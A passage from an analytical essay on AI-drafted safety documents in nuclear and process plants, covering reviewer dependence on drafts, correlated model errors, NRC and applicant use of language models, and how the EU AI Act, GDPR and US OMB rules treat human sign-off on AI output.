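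Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asks whether people produce good safety cases because they struggle with them or in spite of the struggle. An AI that removes the struggle does harm if the struggle improves the safety case, and helps if the struggle is only an obstacle. Bloomfield says engineers should have to justify using AI for now, but expects that one day they will have to justify not using it.

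How much a plant loses by having an AI write the draft probably depends on the document. Reformatting a calibration procedure involves little new analysis, so the plant loses little, provided someone compares the result with the old text. In a hazard analysis, listing the hazards is nearly the whole job, so the plant loses more. A safety argument is somewhere in between.

Graydon and Lehman's survey covers work up to early 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. A good enough model might detect the contradictory test result. But the plant would then rely on the AI for analysis as well as wording, and could no longer defend the arrangement by saying that the AI only drafts.

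### The case for building these tools

Researchers who build AI tools for safety analysis can reply that people are not very good at this work either. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions an air traffic control safety case that may exceed 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of such cases can end up checking the presentation more than the argument. Yu and colleagues had four models review safety arguments against explicit criteria. They found the models useful as assistants, although the models sometimes invented problems or gave comments too generic to help, and concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

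An AI may also find hazards that people miss. In *Beyond Words* (2024), models were slightly less accurate than human experts at analysing risks but found a larger share of the known ones. Models that could retrieve reference documents added valid risks to the researchers' own list in about half of the test scenarios. The experts added none and took at least seven times as long. Those models are now old, so current ones may well do better. These results are a serious argument against keeping AI out of hazard analysis, because people working alone also miss hazards.

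Speed is the other attraction. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that produces about 200 rows of a HAZOP worksheet in 20 minutes, so that engineers can concentrate on critical review. If an engineer spent two minutes on each row, the review would take nearly seven hours, and none of that time would go towards looking for missing rows. Liang and Sin acknowledge that few industrial HAZOPs are available for comparison, so they rely on expert opinion rather than direct validation.

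People who build AI tools for hazard analysis know that simply asking a model to list hazards is not enough. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* rejects one-off prompts as unfit for safety engineering. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) has a model fill in particular steps of STPA, a structured hazard analysis method, in the hope of reducing engineers' mental load and making the results more consistent. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the developers of an AI tool for STPA applied the method to the tool itself. One hazard they found was that the tool might email a report while validation errors were still unresolved.

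Parasoft, which sells software testing tools, replied to the NASA paper in *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development* (Kirilenko, 2025). Kirilenko agrees that a qualified person must build and sign the final argument. He proposes limiting the model to verified test results and linking every claim to its evidence. Like retrieval, this does much less to prevent omissions, because a hazard that nobody tested for has no test result to link to.

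### When the draft supplies the opinion

A safety document usually ends in a judgement, for example that a risk is low enough to accept. Experiments on ordinary writing suggest that an AI's wording can influence such judgements. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier studies in which biased writing assistants shifted the opinions people expressed in their text and the attitudes they held afterwards. In the paper's own study, people whose assistant offered opinionated suggestions at the cursor moved from searching their memory for ideas to evaluating and elaborating on its suggestions. An engineer who does the same with a safety argument will consider the AI's reasons carefully but may never look for others.

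People who have already formed an opinion may still accept an AI's version of it with little editing. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions, noted their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. An AI then wrote a version from the rating, the notes or the paragraph, and the researchers asked the writers to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor.

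The writers had their own text to compare with the AI's and still changed little of it, which suggests that preparation alone may not make reviewers more critical. But many of the unedited paragraphs may have been accurate enough, and nobody's safety depended on them. Reviewing a political opinion also differs from reviewing a hazard because there is no physical component, such as an isolation valve, to find.

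### Listing the hazards first

A plant can have reviewers list the hazards themselves before they see the AI's draft. For the high-pressure trip, the engineer would trace the equipment and write down every way it could fail. Anything on the engineer's list but not in the draft is a possible omission to check. The draft may also include a hazard that the engineer missed.

Siddique has modelled how much this might help. Let *h* be the share of hazards an engineer finds alone and *q* the share the AI finds alone. If the engineer starts from the AI's list, the share they find between them is

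*q* + (1 − *q*) × *s* × *t* × *h*

where *s* is how much of the engineer's ability survives seeing the list, and *t* is the effect of having less time. If the engineer goes first, the share is

*h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *q*

where *a* allows for good suggestions that the engineer rejects and for the AI's tendency to stay close to the engineer's list. With *h* = 0.85, *q* = 0.65, *s* = 0.168, *t* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.49, the AI-first method finds 68% of the hazards and the engineer-first method finds 90%. The engineer alone would find 85%.

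Siddique chose these values for illustration and did not measure them. The comparison is also uneven, because the 90% assumes that the engineer has all the time the job needs, while the 68% assumes that managers have cut the time by 40%. Siddique says that time pressure affects an engineer who goes first as well. Applying it to both methods, by multiplying *h* by *t* in the second formula too, gives a different picture:

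| | Full time | Time cut by 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer starts from the AI's list | 70% | 68% |
| Engineer lists hazards first, then sees the AI's | 90% | 67% |

On these assumptions, having the engineer list hazards before seeing the AI's list helps a lot if the engineer has enough time, but not at all if the plant has already put the time saved by the AI to other use. Once the AI's *q* exceeds about 0.9, starting from its list is better even when the engineer has full time, because an engineer who goes first will still reject some of its good suggestions.

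There is little direct evidence. Siddique cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on AI advice when the task made them think before accepting it. That supports the general idea, but the experiment did not test whether engineers find missing hazards. The British writers are a warning that a reviewer might make a list and then approve the draft anyway. A plant could guard against this by having the reviewer record where the draft covers each item on the list, or why it doesn't need to.

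Siddique calls for controlled studies with safety engineers, and a plant could run a small one. It would take an old hazard analysis that its engineers trust, delete several hazards, and give the shortened version to reviewers who have not seen the original. Half of the reviewers would list hazards themselves before reading it, and the plant would count how many of the deleted hazards each group put back.

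## When the check depends on the draft

An engineer who lists the hazards before reading an AI's draft can compare the draft with that list. If the engineer reads the draft first, they learn much about the job from the document they are checking, and may pick up its mistakes about the plant. Safety engineers call this dependence, the degree to which one check is more likely to fail because an earlier step has failed.

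### An alarm on the same sensor

In layer of protection analysis, a method used in the process industries, engineers estimate how often something that could cause an accident happens, then multiply by the probability that each protective layer fails to stop it. Engineers can count a layer only if it is independent of the cause and of the other layers.

Suppose a controller uses a pressure sensor to adjust the heater in the pressure vessel. Once in ten years the sensor drifts and reads low, so the controller keeps heating. A high-pressure alarm prompts the operator to switch the heater off, and the alarm and operator together fail one time in ten. If the alarm has its own sensor, the pressure reaches the trip's set point about once in a hundred years. If the alarm shares the controller's sensor, it stays silent when that sensor drifts, and the trip has to act once in ten years. The alarm then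 gets no credit against sensor drift, although it would still help if the heater's relay stuck on.

A reviewer who learns the facts from the draft should get no credit as a safeguard against the missing valve check because, like an alarm on the drifting sensor, the review relies on the thing it is supposed to check. The old procedure is an independent source of facts. The engineer's memory of calibrating these switches is another, though less reliable.

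The rule for equipment is all or nothing. That is too crude for people, who usually bring some knowledge of their own, and analysts of human error have long used intermediate grades of dependence.

### Five grades of dependence

The best-known grades come from NUREG/CR-1278, a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983. Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), starts with *N*, the probability that someone fails at a task taken alone. If the preceding step has failed, the analyst replaces *N* with a higher figure. When a reviewer checks a draft, the draft is the preceding step, and *N* is the probability that the reviewer would miss an error when working from independent knowledge.

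The table applies the formulas to an illustrative plant where 2% of AI drafts contain a serious error and *N* = 0.1. The last two columns give the share of all documents that go into use with an undetected error.

| Dependence | Probability of a miss, given a faulty draft | With *N* = 0.1 | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.10 | 0.20% | 0.02% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.29% | 0.04% |
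| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.23 | 0.46% | 0.10% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 2% | 2% |

The formulas are easier to understand as mixtures. High dependence is equivalent to the reviewer going along with the draft half the time and reviewing it independently the other half. At low dependence, the reviewer goes along with it one time in 20.

A better reviewer therefore helps little when dependence is high. If training cut *N* from 0.1 to 0.01, an independent reviewer would miss a tenth as many errors, but a highly dependent one would still miss 50.5%, down from 55%. Adding a second independent reviewer cuts undetected errors tenfold, while adding a second highly dependent one cuts them by less than half. The plant would do better to give the second engineer the old procedure and withhold the draft until that engineer has written down the necessary steps.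 If this made the second review fully independent, the share of undetected errors would be 2% × 0.55 × 0.1, or 0.11%.

Swain and Guttmann set the grades largely by judgement, and the analyst also has to use judgement to choose one, considering such things as how close together the two steps are and how similar the people are. Yang and Park set out to give the equations better support in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. In 2021 the NRC published a newer model, which it describes as tracing how the first failure changes the context of the actions that follow. This model suits a faulty draft rather well, because the draft that was missing its valve check also changed what the engineer was looking at, and perhaps how long the engineer's manager expected the job to take.

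All of these methods concern people who work one after another on a task, so applying them to a language model and its reviewer is an analogy. Biro's physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, which would fit high dependence with an *N* of about one in three, but nobody measured how those physicians did without a draft.

### When the worse writer is safer

Suppose a human author makes a serious error in 5% of documents, and an independent reviewer misses one in ten of these errors. Then 0.5% of the documents go into use with an error. The AI in the table makes fewer than half as many errors, but at high dependence 1.1% of its documents go into use with an error.

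The two arrangements break even when the AI's error rate multiplied by its reviewer's miss rate comes to 0.5%. With 2% faulty drafts, the reviewer can miss up to 25% of the errors, which is slightly worse than moderate dependence. With a highly dependent reviewer, the model would have to bring its faulty drafts down to

0.5% / 0.55 ≈ 0.9%

In general, at high dependence the AI's error rate has to be below 2*N*/(1 + *N*) times the human author's, so the plants with the best reviewers have the most to lose. For *N* = 0.1, the limit is about 18% of the author's rate. For an excellent reviewer with *N* = 0.01, it is about 2%, so the AI could make only one-fiftieth as many errors as the author it replaced.

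This comparison favors the human author, though. An engineer who reviews a colleague's draft also learns from it, and may trust the colleague. If that review is also highly dependent, 2.75% of the human documents go into use with an error, and the AI is clearly better. So it matters whether reviewers depend *more* on an AI's draft than on a colleague's, and the evidence is mixed. A colleague can explain why a step is missing, and reviewers tend to know a colleague's weak spots. But the second readers of mammograms described earlier were better at overruling a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI.

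To find out which side of the break-even point it is on, a plant has to measure what share of errors reviewers miss in AI drafts and in human drafts. If it measured only the model's accuracy, the AI in the example would look better than the human author in every case.

### What two years of good drafts do to a reviewer

Dependence can also change while the review procedure stays the same. Stein's paper on nuclear safety review, presented at a conference on probabilistic safety assessment in July 2026, concerns reviewers who receive AI-written summaries, conformance checks and preliminary judgements. He wants them to ask, "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?"

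He expects the answer to get worse with time, for several reasons. After months or years of mostly correct output, reviewers become more inclined to feel reassured when the AI flags no problems. Large technical submissions are hard to absorb in full, so staff have a strong incentive to accept the output of a tool that is supposed to check everything. If the tool also does the routine analysis, people lose practice in the skills they would need to notice its failures, and the organisation can keep producing reviews at the same rate without noticing the loss.

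Responsibility also spreads across a team. Stein cites experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. Each member may assume that someone else has checked, in which case the second signature has, in the table's terms, high dependence on both the first signature and the draft. People in these experiments made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable, but having to comply with a procedure did not protect them in the same way.

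Good intentions don't seem to be enough either. In cockpit simulations that Stein describes, pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert did shut one down when they got such an alert. Organisations can even train people to depend on automation. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot missile operators shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis put much of the blame on training that did too little to teach operators to verify the classification themselves.

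In the illustrative plant, a reviewer whose dependence drifted from low to high would let through nearly four times as many errors, 1.1% instead of 0.29%. A model upgrade that cut faulty drafts from 2% to 0.5% would bring the figure back down to about 0.28%. But if a later update made the model worse, reviewers would no longer be checking its drafts as carefully.

Stein also says that slow review has advantages over decision-making in a cockpit. Reviewers have time, and time pressure helps push people towards quick, intuitive judgements. A nuclear review goes through several layers, such as staff analysis, management oversight and sometimes public comment, and each can catch what the last one missed. Staff also have to justify their conclusions in writing, which makes them engage with the evidence and leaves a record for others to challenge.

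Time helps only if people use it to reason independently, and the layers help only if they don't all start from the same AI summary. A written justification that repeats the AI's reasoning looks like a review but does little to check the draft. The time-pressure experiments that Stein cites tested risky choices in general, and one set found an effect for losses but little effect for pure gains.

His case for drift over years is likewise mostly an extrapolation. As he acknowledges, AI-assisted nuclear review is too new for anyone to have followed reviewers that long, and most of the research comes from settings where decisions take seconds or minutes. The extrapolation is reasonable, since a slow process would not obviously stop people from getting used to a reliable tool.

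Stein wants a qualified person to form an initial assessment before seeing the AI's, but only for the conclusions that matter most to safety, because doing this everywhere would be expensive. He also wants staff to do some reviews without AI to keep their skills, and the organisation to track how often reviewers accept or change the AI's output. If reviewers make fewer changes, they might be checking less carefully, or the drafts might have improved. Stein's other measure, the share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers catch in blind tests, can help distinguish between these explanations.

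### One model at many plants

Plants that use the same model can all end up with the same error. Suppose 50 plants use one model to reformat the calibration procedure for the same make of pressure switch. At a 2% error rate, one procedure will be faulty on average. If the errors are independent, the total will nearly always be between zero and four. If the model makes the same omission whenever it gets the same manual and instructions, there is a 98% chance that no plant has the fault and a 2% chance that all 50 do. Real results would fall between these two cases, because the plants' old procedures differ and the model's output is partly random.

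Human authors would produce more faulty procedures on average, 2.5 at a 5% error rate, but 50 authors are very unlikely to leave out the same line. Once somebody finds a shared fault, though, every plant can correct it. The nuclear industry already circulates reports of such problems between sites.

A shared model can do more damage inside a single plant. The vessel is safe because the controller, the alarm, the trip and any layers beyond them would all have to fail together. Each layer has its own test and maintenance procedures. If one model reformats all of these procedures and tends to merge the final steps, it may drop the last check from several of them, and the plant can no longer multiply the layers' failure probabilities as if they were independent. The three pressure switches failed together in much the same way.

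Reviewers have difficulty seeing this because they usually get one document at a time. Stein argues that if every AI finding were traceable to its sources, organisations could find common errors that people can't see when they review conclusions one by one. Comparing the drafts with one another would probably work better for omissions, since there is no finding to trace.

### A second model as the checker

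A plant short of engineers might have another AI check the draft. This costs little and avoids the lapses that boredom can cause when people review long documents. But the check deserves credit only to the extent that the second model catches the first one's errors.

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Some hoped that several teams writing the same program separately would make different mistakes, so that a majority vote would remove nearly all of them. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 versions of one program and a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

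Language models have even more in common than those programmers, since their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among three or more wrong options would agree at most a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models tended to err alike even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from a second vendor therefore helps less than it seems to.

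The 60% applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a miss rate. The people running a plant need to know how often the checker accepts a draft when the first model has made a serious error. Multiple-choice tests also resemble procedures only loosely, and the models in the study are now old. Still, the result rules out assuming that two models that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred.

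Changing what the checker reads may matter more than changing the model. A second model given only the draft and asked "is this procedure safe?" has little information that the first lacked. The drafting model, if told to go through the old procedure line by line and find each step in the new one, would have a good chance of detecting that the valve check was missing. An ordinary program that matches numbered steps would share even fewer causes of failure with the drafting AI, but it would have trouble matching steps that the AI had legitimately reworded. None of these checks would help if the old procedure was wrong.

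### AI on both sides of a licence

Nuclear licensing relies on two groups of people reading the same case with different interests. The applicant explains why the plant is safe, and the regulator's staff look for reasons to doubt it. In the United States, both have started to use language models.

On the applicants' side, the Department of Energy's demonstration used Everstar's tool, Gordian. Nuclear News reports that the department saw an advantage in the tool's ability to find missing or inconsistent information across source documents that several rounds of human review might miss. The department also found that Gordian needed refinement in distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. For the pressure vessel, that would mean confusing the 100 bar the walls can withstand with the 60 bar at which it normally runs, and a reader who took the figure from the chapter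 would have no reason to question it.

On the regulator's side, NRC staff have had a chatbot called SimplifAI since August 2025. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web. *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, a set of slides by NRC branch chief Nakanishi, gives the most detailed account of its use in reviews. The slides concern requests to run a reactor at higher power. Reviewing such a request covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 technical branches, and the NRC wants to finish in less than 12 months.

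Nakanishi describes versions of the tool with curated documents and prepared prompts. The one for project managers summarises the application and checks whether it addresses the required elements. In a sample prompt, the model has to sort each technical section into one of three bins, using the agency's guidance on graded reviews, and explain its choice. The version for technical reviewers, then still in development, was meant to compare an application with precedents, check it against questions the NRC had asked earlier applicants, and extract the relevant parts of the plant's existing licence. Nakanishi says the AI must always remain an assistance tool with a "human in the loop".

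Nakanishi presents the sorting as a routine administrative task, but if the bins determine how closely staff look at each section, a wrong bin weakens a later check. Under the standards for engineering tools, that is a reason for more assurance. Checking against old questions looks more clearly useful. To find an omission, a reviewer needs a list that the applicant didn't write, and the old questions provide one, although they can only reveal the kinds of gap that NRC staff have found before.

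The applicant's and regulator's tools overlap in their models and their source documents. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes a project in which Lloyd's Register and Microsoft use OpenAI's models to analyse past licensing data and draft new applications for nuclear ships and similar uses. The Microsoft tool in the Idaho study also ran an OpenAI model. The NRC's tool uses a model from the same family and draws on past applications, questions and safety evaluations. If a new reactor has an unusual weakness that does not appear in past documents, the applicant's AI may omit it from the draft and the regulator's AI may not generate a question about it.

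No public case shows this happening. The two sides use different versions, instructions and files, and the NRC's engineers can still ask their own questions. FedScoop reported in March 2026 that most of the NRC's AI uses were still pilots and that the agency was testing models from Google as well as OpenAI. Using a different vendor might reduce the overlap a little, but having a reviewer read the application before consulting any AI would reduce it more.

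The NRC has since become more confident. In June, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reported that Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, credited AI with shortening reviews. The NRC said its plans for 2026 included using AI in acceptance reviews, where staff decide whether an application is complete enough to examine, and trying out AI agents. In September, the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said the NRC was exploring AI in licensing, rulemaking and inspections. *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes her as wanting results "without compromising the quality or independence of our regulatory decisions". She hoped for less administrative work and faster access to information. Both are easier to measure than independence, which would require something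 like Stein's blind tests.

### The objection from AI Now

Guerra and Khlaaf wrote their critique for the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry. Their main argument extends Graydon and Lehman's point about safety arguments to licensing as a whole. Licensing documents are meant to ensure that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them, and an applicant who has an AI write the safety analysis may get the document without gaining that understanding. They also expect automation bias to make expert reviewers miss subtle errors and omissions.

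In the formulas for dependence, the author is only a source of errors, but an author who has worked through the analysis is also available afterwards to answer the regulator's questions and run the plant. A regulator could test whether the applicant's engineers have done that work by questioning them without their tools. If they can defend the analysis, much of the objection no longer applies, whoever wrote the first draft.

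Some of their other points are weaker. They contrast reliability of 95–99% for nuclear systems with a test on which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly. That test measured what 2024 models could recall, which has little to do with how well a current model works from a plant's own files. The accuracy of a text and the reliability of a pump are also different quantities. They predict that careful review of AI drafts would take longer than writing without AI, citing a study in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with early-2025 tools, but the analysts in the Idaho study expected to halve their effort. Neither figure comes from a complete licensing review in which somebody also counted the errors that got through.

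The time available for review, Stein's first protection, is shrinking as AI tools are introduced. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) contrasts the roughly seven years and $500 million spent on NuScale's earlier small-reactor application with a target of 18 months and $10 million. A 2025 executive order set the 18-month deadline. In *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence*, the AI Now Institute objects to this deadline and to another order that put the agency's rulemaking under White House oversight.

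The supply of people who learned to review without AI drafts is also shrinking. NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) records 357 departures and 72 hires in the nine months to the end of June. The agency expected to use about 2,450 full-time posts over the year. AI did not obviously cause this, and hiring nearly matched departures in the last of those quarters, with 55 hires and 68 departures. But NRC says one purpose of SimplifAI is to reduce the risks of staff attrition by making institutional knowledge easier to capture and use. A new reviewer who gets that knowledge through the tool will find it harder to tell when the tool is wrong.

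## How the law decides whether an AI influenced a decision

A reviewer who knows a plant mainly through the tool that wrote the draft still formally makes the decision by signing it. Lenders, doctors and officials also often make decisions where much of the content comes from a machine. Legislators and courts have had to decide when the machine's contribution counts. Their tests are relevant to the premise that a drafting AI makes no decisions, and most give a human signature little weight. They did not write these tests for maintenance procedures, so some apply to the missing valve check only by analogy.

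### Safety components in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, have to manage the risks, make human oversight possible and show that the systems perform accurately. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, if that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. It can also have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

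Much therefore depends on the term "safety component". The 2024 version of Article 3(14) covers a component that "fulfils a safety function" for a product or an AI system, and also one "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety" of people, or endangers property. The European Commission gives the example of an AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The provider intends the AI to save gas, which is not a safety function, so it does not meet the first part of the definition. It still meets the second part if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire.

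This reasoning from consequences is similar to the concept of tool impact in the engineering standards. The Commission counts incorrect outputs as malfunctions, and its examples of danger include an AI that "prevents a protective response". Three shut isolation valves prevent the high-pressure trip from responding. The drafting AI would probably not be covered anyway, because it is not a component of the vessel or the trip. The Commission's example for pressure equipment is an AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown.

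In July 2026 the EU narrowed its definition of a safety component because, according to the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old wording left providers unsure whether their systems qualified. An AI now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve solely for purposes such as "user assistance", automation or convenience do not qualify. The Commission's draft from May had a similar list of exclusions, but it did not include user assistance, which a company selling a drafting AI could easily use to describe its product. The recital does not discuss the wording about failure, but it shifts the emphasis of the definition towards what the provider intends.

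### Text in a power station

If the vessel is in a power station, the rules on critical infrastructure apply when the state has formally identified the operator as a critical entity, according to the Commission's draft. Recital 55 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*) describes the relevant safety components as systems that "directly protect the physical integrity" of the infrastructure. The European Commission concludes that "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented" systems fall outside this category, and a drafting AI is informational on almost any reading.

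The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are less clear than the rule. An AI that lets staff query a technical guide for network maintenance is out of scope, and this is the closest example to a drafting AI. A real-time translation tool for a transport control centre is in scope, although it also only produces language for people to act on. The Commission's reason is that staff need the tool to communicate with drivers and passengers, which contributes to safety. A technician needs the calibration procedure for much the same reason. The difference may be that nobody reviews a live translation before acting on it, but the Commission does not give that reason.

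Two of the electricity examples are hard to reconcile. An AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdown procedures, is in scope. An AI that detects anomalies in grid data "so that they are checked by the human operator" is out of scope, because it only enriches the operator's decision. The examples seem to differ mainly in how prominently the operator appears in the description. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission insists that human involvement does not affect whether a use is high-risk.

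Another example is an AI that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance. The Commission excludes it because the existing safety systems "remain independently operational". This is a sensible reason for that AI, since the safety systems would still work if it failed. The same reason would not justify excluding an AI that drafts procedures for the safety systems themselves, because its error can disable the system the operator relies on.

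### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Some systems with a use listed in Annex III can still avoid the high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts them if they pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", in the wording that Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes. The provider has to show that it intends the system for at least one of these tasks:

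- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as polishing a text someone has drafted
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files

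The European Commission says that an AI materially influences a decision if it affects the decision's substance and thereby its outcome. It wants authorities to read the exemptions narrowly. General background, such as references to the relevant legal provisions, counts as preparation, but a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case does not.

If the drafting AI did need an exemption, its provider could make a good case for the calibration procedure. The Commission accepts changes to the format, structure or presentation of data as procedural tasks, and the plant asked only for a new format. The old procedure was also finished human work, which an AI may improve as long as it does not produce a "materially different result". A procedure without its valve check is different, but the exemption depends on what the provider intends the AI to do, so an unintended omission would not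 remove it. In the Commission's reading, nobody assesses the risk separately once the system meets one of the conditions for exemption, even though "certain risks might remain".

If the AI wrote a new procedure from the manufacturer's manual, that use would be harder to exempt, because the AI would be supplying the content. Drafting a recommendation on whether a plant change needs a full safety evaluation seems even less like preparation.

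The Commission says a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", such as a signature. Human involvement can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but the task must in fact be one or the other. The Act also requires human oversight of all high-risk systems, so it would be odd if human involvement alone were enough to take a system out of the class.

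The Commission treats several models as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, including when they are agents that pass work to one another. Fox's tool for 50.59 paperwork makes more than 80 separate model calls for one stage. If a European product worked this way for a use in Annex III, its provider could not claim an exemption for each call by describing it as a small procedural task.

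Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for an exemption. They must document the exemption before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can overrule them and impose penalties. But a drafting AI that falls outside Annex III needs no exemption, so its provider doesn't have to document one.

### Dates and status

These duties are not yet in force. The amending regulation postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* also gives 2 August 2028 as the date for the provisions that narrow the definition of a safety component.

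The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and the consultation closed on 23 July (DLA Piper, 2026). The Commission's page for them offers only the draft. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says that there is no formal timetable for adopting the guidelines and that even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft predates the July amendment, so the Commission will have to revise at least the chapter on safety components.

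### A score that others draw strongly on

EU data protection law uses a different test, which is whether a decision is based solely on automated processing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article seems not to apply when a human makes the final decision.

The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract (C-634/21). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline, kept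 the details secret and pointed out that its customers made the actual decisions. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The judges wanted to close a legal gap that would have left the applicant without an explanation. If the court had held that only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the applicant an explanation, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The same problem could arise between a plant and its AI vendor after an accident. The vendor would say that the plant's engineer made the decision, and the engineer could not explain why the model had merged the last few lines of the procedure.

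Article 22 does not cover a calibration procedure, because the procedure is not a decision about an individual. The Court's reasoning is still useful, because the Court considered what the person with the final say does with the output. By analogy, the AI at Bhandari's drug company in practice set the risk ratings, because the quality team approved every rating it proposed. The Stanford clinicians who discarded more than nine in ten drafts did not draw strongly on them.

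The Court gave no figure for how often people must follow an AI's output before it counts as strongly influencing their decisions. A high approval rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers should approve nearly every draft if nearly every draft is correct. To tell whether reviewers are deferring to the AI or agreeing with it on their own judgment, a plant would have to look at what they do with incorrect drafts.

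### Reasons that a clinician can check

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let the clinician "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the clinician does not have to "rely primarily" on it. In guidance revised in January 2026, FDA recommends that developers explain the software's inputs, logic, underlying data and known limitations in plain language. Software for urgent decisions has difficulty qualifying for the exemption, because the clinician may not have time to review the basis of a recommendation.

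This test fits the purpose of a review better than the others, because under it a signature counts only if the person signing had the means to disagree. By analogy, a draft procedure would pass if the reviewer also received the old text, the manual and a few free days to check it, but not if the reviewer received only the draft on a busy afternoon.

But someone who can review a recommendation may still review it badly. The physicians in Biro's study had the patient's message and the AI's reply in front of them, and they still missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Omissions add another difficulty, because a missing step comes with no basis to review. The engineer would have one only if the AI also listed every step of the old procedure and showed what happened to each.

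### A principal basis for a decision

Under memorandum M-25-21, which the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, a federal agency's use of AI is high-impact when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This applies even if a human oversees the AI. Agencies must presume that some uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure. They must test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who oversee it, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

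"A principal basis" is a higher threshold than "materially influencing". If an AI summary is one of five documents that an official weighs, it may well affect the substance of the decision without being a principal basis for it. But if an AI drafts a procedure for an engineer to sign, and the engineer corrects a part number and approves the rest, the AI's text is the basis of nearly everything in the procedure.

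OMB's rules bind NRC but not private plants. Nakanishi's prompt for sorting the sections of a licensing application into bins shows how they might apply. If staff rely mainly on the bin to decide how closely to examine a section, the model's output is arguably a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on safety. If staff sort the sections themselves first and then use the model to look for disagreements, it probably is not. The software is the same in both cases, so NRC cannot classify it without knowing how its staff use it.

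### The calibration procedure under each test

| Test | What triggers it | What a human signature changes | The procedure that lost its valve check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, safety component of a product | The provider intends a safety function or, in the 2024 wording, failure endangers people or property | Nothing | Not caught, because the AI is not part of the vessel or the trip |
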